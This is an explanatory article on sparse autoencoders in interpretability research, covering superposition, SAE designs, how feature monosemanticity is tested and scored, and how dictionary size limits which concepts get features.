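# Why some sparse autoencoder features lack a single stable meaning, and how they are handled

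## What does it mean for a feature to have one meaning?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break each internal state of a larger network into a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, called its dictionary. SAEs appeal to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, because they expect each dictionary entry, or "feature", to stand for one thing that a person can name. Many features come close to this, but many others respond to several unrelated things, change meaning with context, or don't reappear when someone retrains the SAE.

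### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron, and a first guess is that each neuron detects one thing.

Individual neurons usually don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts like this are called polysemantic, and we can't tell which concept is present just from knowing that one is active. A unit that responds to one coherent concept is called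 monosemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

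In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in a small network trained to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. They varied how often each concept was absent. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31, so one concept at full strength looks like each of its neighbours at about a third of full strength. This false signal is called interference. Rare concepts seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out weak false signals, so for rare concepts the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.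 Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition and polysemanticity also differ, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Their model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it encounters four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train cleaner models, the group chose to leave the language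 model as it was and decompose its activations afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation vector really is a sum of a few concept directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Call the activation vector x, with n numbers in it, and let m be the number of features, usually several times n. The encoder computes

f = σ(Ex + a)

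where E is a matrix with one row per feature, a is a list of m offsets, and σ is a function that turns most of the results into zero and leaves none negative. The output f is the sparse code. Its entry fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the feature is active on a token when fᵢ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the base vector of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature thus has two parts, a rule for when it is active and a vector that it contributes. Training adjusts E, a, b and all the base vectors together to make the loss small over millions or billions of activation vectors:

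L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers fix the length of each base vector dᵢ at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, without making the code any sparser. The loss doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that a code that is both accurate and sparse will also be meaningful.

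The penalty one would really like is a count of the active features. The average of that count over tokens is L0, the standard measure of how sparse an SAE is. A count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so the original design penalises the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm) instead. That has a side effect: it also pushes down the strengths of features that ought to be active. Later designs mostly try to avoid this, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the main ones:

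- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, set negative values to zero and rely on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k values per token over a whole batch, so one token can use more features than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs set to zero every value below a threshold, which training learns separately for each feature, and penalise L0 itself by way of an approximate gradient.

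Features also differ widely in how often they are active. A dead feature never or almost never activates, so its place in the dictionary is wasted. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, while *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts a feature as dead if it never activates on the evaluation data. Figures for dead features from different papers are hard to compare unless the cut-offs agree. Dense features, by contrast, are active on a large share of tokens, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as more than 10%.

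### A worked example

Two dimensions and three features are enough to show what the loss does. Let the base vectors be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, and let b be zero. The activation to rebuild is x = (1.2, 1.6). At least three codes rebuild it exactly:

| Code (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Active features | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 |
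| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2.0 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so the last row is best because it has the smallest penalty. With λ = 0.1, the penalty also pushes strengths down, as described above, and the best code is slightly weaker than the one in the last row, with f₃ = 1.95, because the small error this adds is less than the reduction in the penalty.

The encoder has to compute such a code in a single step. If its rows equal the base vectors and its offsets are zero, Ex is (1.2, 1.6, 2.0). A ReLU leaves all three values unchanged, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2.0 and rebuilds x exactly. A ReLU SAE has to learn different rows and offsets to come near the same result. Bricken and colleagues found that training had tilted apart the encoder rows of features with similar base vectors, which reduces crosstalk.

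Suppose d₁ represents French text and d₂ represents legal text. The activation could come from a French contract, where both concepts are present, or from a third concept, such as recipes, that the network stores along d₃. The activation is identical in both cases, and the loss is lower with the single feature either way. Choosing the sparser code therefore relies on an assumption about how the network stores concepts, and that assumption can be wrong for any particular activation.

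### Why a dictionary is not a basis

A basis of an n-dimensional space has exactly n vectors, none of which is a linear combination of the others, so every point has exactly one set of coordinates. A dictionary with more features than dimensions is overcomplete and cannot be a basis. In the example, d₃ equals 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, and the table lists three sets of coordinates for one point.

The literature uses "basis vector" loosely, and a base vector in an SAE is a basis vector only in this loose sense. Bricken and colleagues write of an "overcomplete linear basis", and the abstract of *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025) describes an overcomplete basis in which each basis vector is monosemantic. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) uses "basis vectors" for the unknown directions inside the network,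 which the decoder only approximates.

Calling an overcomplete dictionary a basis is misleading because its vectors, unlike those of a true basis, do not determine the coordinates. When a feature is active also depends on the encoder and the sparsity rule, so its vector alone does not give its full meaning.

### The two papers of 2023

Two groups working in parallel established the method for language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, in the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

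Cunningham and colleagues' "ambitious dream" was a complete list of a model's features that people could understand and that would support a guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception. Elhage and colleagues had called this enumerative safety. Bricken and colleagues listed more limited uses, including monitoring a network for a particular feature and turning features up or down to change its behaviour predictably. They took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

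Anthropic's features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons. One of the Anthropic authors rated features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it, while the median score for features was 12. The sample was small, with 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons. In the dictionary of 4,096 features that the group studied most closely, the ratings left out 168 dead features and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer gives to its predictions.

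Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE features with neurons, random directions and two classical statistical decompositions, using an explanation score, which measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where it activates. The SAE features scored much higher in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Their best example is a feature active on apostrophes; removing it mainly makes the model less likely to predict a following "s", as in "let's". The first five features they list from one dictionary are less impressive and probably more typical, since the order of features is arbitrary. Their scores range from −0.11 to 0.57, and the highest-scoring description combines the number 5 with personal names and some nouns.

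Neither group claimed to have fully solved the problem. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. As they varied the sparsity weight, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they did not believe their features were completely monosemantic, and suspected that some of the mixing of meanings was hidden in the features' weak activations.

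### Four requirements

"One stable meaning" can mean four different things. The tokens that activate a feature should share one concept. Changing the feature should have one describable effect on the model's output. The meaning should hold in every context and at every activation strength. The feature should also reappear when someone repeats the training with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. A feature can meet any one of these criteria and fail another, and there are published examples of most combinations.

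Bricken and colleagues wanted a feature's effect on later layers to be consistent with the description of what activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that what activates a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models often doesn't match its effect on the output. They projected each feature's base vector onto the model's vocabulary to get the 20 tokens it most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much turning the feature up after a neutral opening phrase raises the probability of the list's top token. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Another, in layer 22, makes the model write about hair and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Features rarely scored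 high on both. Those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

A feature with a low output score can still have a coherent effect. When Arad and colleagues turned the "primary" feature up far enough, the model repeated the word "school" rather than "primary", much as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Both scores also depend on one short list of tokens, so a feature for an abstract idea with no typical vocabulary would score badly on both. This may partly explain why features in the middle layers scored badly.

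Even the best-known good feature is less consistent when it is weakly active. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds mainly to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5, so someone who looked only at the strongest examples would see almost nothing but Arabic. Across all strengths the share is 81%, compared with 0.13% of the training tokens, which seems to meet the requirement of one concept. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have a larger effect on the output. This is convincing for a one-layer model, where effects are close to proportional to strength, but they concede that the argument is not conclusive for deeper models. A feature's meaning can also vary with context. For example, a feature active on the word "too" might cover both "also"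 and "excessively".

Checking whether a feature reappears in another SAE requires a rule for when two features count as the same. The common rule compares their base vectors and accepts a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by the share of other SAEs, identical except for the seed, that contain a match. A feature is unstable if most of those SAEs contain no match for it. The paper uses a stricter definition, under which an unstable feature reappears in at most 5% of them.

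A feature can have a clear meaning in one SAE and not reappear in another trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small model, with the same data in the same order, and paired up their features as closely as possible. One feature in the first SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, a description with an explanation score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the second SAE responds to single characters or short strings inside longer words, and the similarity between the two features is 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast, so it shows that such features exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

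Conversely, a base vector can reappear without its effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its partner from another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair failed if the difference between the changes was more than half the size of the first change. In one layer of the image model DINOv2, 512 of the sampled pairs were strong matches, with cosines above 0.7 for both base vectors and encoder rows, yet 208 of them failed. Li also built an artificial case by shuffling the encoder rows among an SAE's features while leaving the base vectors in place. All 640 pairs tested then had a cosine of 1 between base vectors, and all failed. A strict definition of reappearance therefore has to cover the codes as well as the vectors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*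 (2026) says that, with unlimited data, independent trainings should give approximately the same dictionary and sparse codes, apart from the order and sign of the features.

Some features appear to lack a single meaning only because of how meaning is measured. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two language models trained with different random seeds. They found a pair whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 but whose estimated effects on the possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both features are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both strongly promote the full stop that comes next. The negative correlation came entirely from small effects on other tokens, which the model had probably already ruled out.

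## How is single meaning tested, and how many features pass?

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers leave most of the testing to language models. These tests take little human effort, but they don't quite measure whether a feature has a single meaning.

### The automated test

The standard test has four steps:

1. Researchers run a large sample of text through the model and its SAE and record where a feature is active.
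2. A language model, the explainer, reads some of the activating passages and writes a short description of what they share.
3. A language model acting as the judge reads the description and some new text, and predicts where in that text the feature is active.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activations. The level of agreement is the explanation score.

OpenAI published the first version of this test in 2023, for neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the method, which is called simulation. GPT-4 read five of the excerpts that activated a neuron most, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict the activation of every token in new excerpts, on the same scale. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Only about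 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher.

Simulation is slow because it predicts a value for every token, so in 2024 the research group EleutherAI replaced it with two yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in each passage are the right ones. Five examples take about 4 seconds instead of 74, and explaining and scoring 1.5 million features costs about $1,300 instead of roughly $200,000. The combined detection and fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores at 0.61, so they are a reasonable substitute on average but can disagree with simulation about a particular feature.

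*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives an idea of what a detection score means, although it tests neurons rather than SAE features. For each of 100 neurons, a small OpenAI model described the passages that activated the neuron most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Neurons in a small ordinary transformer averaged 0.565, barely better than guessing, and neurons in a wider one averaged 0.667. Neurons in a third transformer, as wide as the second but with only a few neurons active at a time, averaged 0.866.

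Some tests don't require a description of the feature. In an intruder test, a person or a language model sees several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to identify the one that doesn't. Human raters can also grade the activating passages directly, for example from 1 to 5 for how consistently they express one concept. A bad description can't affect either result, but both depend heavily on which passages the researchers choose to show. Passages taken from the feature's strongest activations will usually look more uniform than passages taken from its whole activation range.

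### Two meanings and a perfect score

Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose the explainer has seen only the Socrates passages and writes "mentions of Socrates". In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, the feature has about a 90% chance of never being active. In that case, a judge that predicts no activity is right on every token, and the incomplete description gets a perfect score. Features that are active almost everywhere have the opposite problem, because a random sample contains hardly any inactive text on which a description could be wrong.

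Detection avoids this by including activating passages on purpose. Suppose the judge is given 20 passages, of which five mention Socrates, five mention Los Angeles and ten don't activate the feature. With the description "mentions of Socrates", it gets 15 right, for a score of 0.75, which is at least a warning that the description is incomplete. But if the explainer was given both kinds of passage, it can write "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles". The judge then gets all 20 right, so a feature with two unrelated meanings scores 1.

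Zhang and Wang conclude that explanation scores measure whether someone can describe a feature's behaviour in words, not whether the feature has one meaning. This seems to be a decisive objection to treating a high score as proof of monosemanticity. It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice, since nobody has counted how many high-scoring descriptions are lists of separate meanings.

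The choice of text can also inflate a feature's score. When Cunningham and colleagues scored their features only on randomly chosen passages, instead of a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, the scores fell significantly, though the features still scored higher than the alternatives. A description can also score well despite being too broad. Zhang and Wang cite an example from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which the description "stop" scores well for a feature that is actually active on "don't stop" and "can't stop". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point to earlier work in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset that researchers used to identify it.

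A low score, however, may result from a poor description. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had a language model write new text to fit the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. The text activated the feature only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and the layer. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is fairly specific, but its default description, about web development and programming instructions, misses what it is specific to. A passage written to match that description didn't activate the feature at all. He and colleagues trained their own explainer, using the feature's real activations as feedback, and its description names the programming language Dart and one of its libraries. A passage written from the new description activated the feature at 136, well above the recorded maximum of 81.

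### Silence where the feature should be active

The tests so far check what the passages that activate a feature have in common. They are weak at finding similar passages that don't activate it. If all the passages that activate a feature are harmful requests, it looks like a detector of harmful requests, but it may respond to only some of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature activates on new text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating snippets, without a description of the feature, and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. In early trials, adding a description made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because descriptions were often too general, so they left it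 out.

The researchers sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Only 2,061 were testable. The rest were active too rarely to supply 15 snippets from 2 million tokens, or stopped responding when the researchers cut the text to ten tokens on either side. Of the testable features, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 were active on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 on at most a fifth.

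The failures seem to come from the features rather than from unsuitable text written by the language model. In a small test, annotators compared new snippets with a feature's real examples without knowing where each snippet came from. They judged 79% of the 62 snippets that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 snippets that did activate it.

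About 6% of the features that do well on the usual test miss at least half of the cases they appear to cover. That is a modest share, though the filter probably favoured simple and common features. Average sensitivity also falls as the dictionary grows, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline across seven SAE designs on two language models.

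### SAEs on networks with random weights

A feature can also score highly without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were fully randomised, some kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and some were the original models before training.

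For comparison, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. No description should be able to predict a feature's activity there, and the scores were close to chance. For the largest model, however, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The test distinguished trained from random versions better in small models. In Pythia-70M the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

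The random models' features seem to pass because most of them respond to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but in the random models it stayed narrow for most features. A random network still turns each word into a recognisable vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for a word such as "Tuesday", which the judge can easily interpret.

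Such a feature arguably has a single meaning, but it has no connection with learning, and an average score doesn't distinguish it from features that do reflect learning. Heap and colleagues don't deny that some SAE features reflect learned computation. They recommend routinely running the same test on a randomised model, and measuring how abstract the features are as well as how easy they are to describe.

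### Features that contribute most

An average over features gives a feature that contributes almost nothing the same weight as one that makes up a large part of every reconstruction. Zhang and Wang object to this on the ground that people use a dictionary as a whole. They treat it as a set of coordinates for explaining what a model does, and call a suitable coordinate an atomic interpretable unit. Ideally, each feature would stand for one concept and each concept would have one feature. That gives their five criteria:

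- No two features duplicate each other.
- The dictionary covers all the relevant concepts.
- Each feature is monosemantic.
- There are no dead features.
- Only a few features are active on any input.

To find the features that matter most, they define the dominance of feature i on an input x as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

For the code (0.6, 0.8, 1) from the earlier example, the three dominances are 25%, 33% and 42%. Averaging over many inputs gives a feature's mean dominance. Mean dominance is distributed very unevenly. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries have thousands of features. But dominance measures a feature's share of the code, and Arad and colleagues' results show that a strongly active feature can have little effect on the output.

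Zhang and Wang's test is called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). They rank an SAE's features by mean dominance, divide them into quarters and sample 20 from each, excluding features that are active in fewer than 80 passages. The explainer reads the 20 passages that activate a feature most, without seeing the activation values, and is told to describe the feature in no more than 15 words. Each test question then gives the judge three other passages, with high, medium and low activation, to put in order using only the description. A feature's score is the share of its 20 questions for which the judge gets the whole order right. Random guessing would get one in six right, or about 17%.

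DAME tests whether a description can be used to order passages by how strongly they activate a feature, which yes-or-no questions ignore. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features and wrote two descriptions of each. Both named the right triggers, but one swapped strong and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. The yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22, since both descriptions predict activity in the same places. However, DAME can't rule out a feature with two meanings, because a short description can name both. "Socrates or Los Angeles" is only four words long, and in practice the explainer exceeded its length limit, averaging about 23 words.

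The main result covers more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. In 65.2% of the SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored lower than the other three quarters. Average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

The difference is highly statistically significant but small. A gap of 2.3 percentage points over 20 questions is less than half a question per feature, and Cohen's d, the standardised effect size, is 0.28, near the conventional mark for a small effect. Differences between models are far larger. Features from SAEs on OPT-125M, a small Meta model, averaged around 44%, while those on most other models averaged above 60%. Membership in the dominant quarter is therefore a weak indicator of whether a particular feature is good.

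The gap is wider for some designs, at 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 for TopK, compared with 1.1 for ReLU. JumpReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, show no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because those SAEs weren't very sparse. The Gated ones had a median L0 of 1,383, more than the number of dimensions in the activations they reconstructed. Zhang and Wang also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with controlled sparsity and 128 known concepts, and tested them without a language model as judge. The deficit appeared in 71 of them, including all 15 JumpReLU SAEs.

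Other checks support the direction of the effect more than its size. Dominant features tend to be active more often, but a gap of about 2 points remains when they are compared with features of similar frequency. Longer descriptions don't remove the gap either. Its size depends heavily on which language models explain and judge the features. Zhang and Wang had used Mistral-7B, a fairly weak model, for both roles. When they tried every combination of Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on six SAEs, the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. Among SAEs for larger models, 75% of those for Gemma 2 9B showed a deficit, but only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did. The abstract's phrase "systematically less interpretable" is too strong for the Qwen3 SAEs.

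Dominant features also duplicate each other more. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant when their base vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as active features overall. Some of these pairs divide one effect between two contexts, which the paper calls feature sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". Their base vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. Adding either vector to the model's activations raised the score of the next word "aim" on most of 18 prompts. Each feature is easy to describe and might well pass an explanation test, but a researcher who read only the descriptions would think the two represented different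 things.

### Tests with known labels

If people have already labelled the text, researchers can test features against the labels and need neither an explainer nor a judge. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this to compare SAE features with the raw coordinates of a model's activation vectors, which they call neurons. They took k labels, such as noun and verb, and looked at how each unit's activation is distributed under each label. Their separability score is

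D = √( (H(M) − average of H(Pᵢ)) / log₂ k )

where Pᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activation under label i, M is the equal mixture of all k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the unit behaves identically under every label and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A unit can therefore respond to several labels and still score well, as long as it responds to each at a different strength. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B:

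| Labels | Neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features score higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE scores highest. Part of this advantage may come from how the score is calculated, because a unit whose activations all fall under one label automatically gets a 1. This can happen with a rare feature just because it is active only a few times, and larger dictionaries usually have more rare features.

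A cruder measure from the same study gave less favourable results for SAE features. For each of four parts of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation and checked how many units the lists had in common. The overlap across all four lists was about 38% for neurons and still about 18% for the smaller SAE. They also tried to remove single concepts from the model. When they reduced each unit's activation only as far as its current strength indicated the unwanted concept, SAE features gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant units off completely, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. Switching features off should have worked well if each stood for just one of the labelled concepts, so many of them evidently carried something else too.

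These tests all depend on having suitable labels. A feature may have a clear meaning that no dataset has a label for. It may also look mixed because the labels sort examples by a different property, as a feature for sport would if the labels were "noun" and "verb". *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) names the need for external labels as the main limitation of such scores. One alternative for image models treats a feature as monosemantic if a separate network rates the images that activate it as similar to one another. This removes the need for labels, but the result then depends on that network.

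Words with several senses make a sharper test, since the token is the same and only the meaning differs. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth. The test compares the SAE's most active feature for the word in each sentence. The two sentences should share that feature only when the word has the same sense in both.

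The test needs both same-sense and different-sense pairs. An SAE that activates features at random almost never repeats a feature, so it separates different senses perfectly but fails on the same-sense pairs. On a measure that combines how often matching senses share a feature with how often a shared feature means matching senses, ReLU SAEs did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The two newer designs scored lower even though their developers introduced them because they reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity. However, the comparison comes mainly from one layer of GPT-2 small, with SAEs trained by default on text from the same source as the test. Accuracy rose with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 times the number of dimensions.

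Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may represent something other than the word's sense, such as grammar or position. The SAE would then fail the test even if a slightly less active feature distinguished the senses.

### What share of features have one meaning?

Tian and colleagues' sample allows a rough count for one large SAE. Of the testable features, 65% pass if an explanation score of 0.9 is enough, and 61% pass if they must also be active on more than half of the newly written snippets. The features that meet both requirements make up only 12.7% of all 10,000 in the sample, but most of the rest are features that the study couldn't test, which may be better or worse than the tested ones. The 61% may also be too high, because a feature with two meanings, such as Socrates and Los Angeles, could meet both requirements.

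Researchers choose where to set the cut-offs, and other tests don't produce a comparable number. DAME's accuracy of about 64% is the share of questions that the judge ordered correctly, not the share of features that are monosemantic. Separability scores are also averages, and they change with the set of labels.

Different tests can give different results for the same features. Zhang and Wang ran a yes-or-no test on the features of two SAEs in which the dominant quarter had scored 11.8 and 9.5 points worse than the rest with DAME. On the yes-or-no test, the dominant quarter scored practically the same as the rest, ahead by 0.1 and 0.4 points. A description can be good enough to identify where a feature is active but not where it is strongly active, so whether the feature passes depends on which of the two the test measures.

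## What does limited compute leave out?

Some features lack a single meaning because their dictionary is too small or its training stopped too early. Larger dictionaries and longer training both require more compute. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, note that the compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed compute budget, a dictionary eight times as large can therefore train on only an eighth as many tokens.

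Researchers also have to choose L0, the average number of features active on each token. A higher L0 reduces the reconstruction error but leaves more features to interpret per token.

### More concepts than features

If a network stores M concepts and the dictionary has only m features, at least M − m concepts can't have a feature of their own. The reconstruction may leave out such a concept, which then becomes part of the error. Several features may also describe it jointly. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A concept without its own feature may also share one with other concepts, which makes that feature polysemantic.

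*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example of unrelated meanings sharing one feature. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one is active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, characters in the Transformers franchise. A dictionary of 131,072 features trained on the same data has separate features for these.

A missing feature is harder to notice because there is nothing to inspect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for purple underparts in a set of labelled bird photographs. None of the four images returned showed any. Very few birds in the set have purple underparts, so the SAE had too few examples to learn a feature for them.

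Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show why with a simple model in which each feature represents one concept. Each time a concept occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no feature and the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Giving concept i a feature therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which the concept occurs. Giving the N available features to the N most frequent concepts minimizes the loss.

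Rare concepts are also slower to learn. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average training signal for a feature's base vector is proportional to how often the feature is active. A feature active on one token in a million gets a thousandth as much signal as a feature active on one token in a thousand.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

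Templeton and colleagues, at Anthropic, were among the first to train SAEs on a large commercial model. They trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Each explained at least 65% of the variance. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features | Dead | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
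| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many in use.

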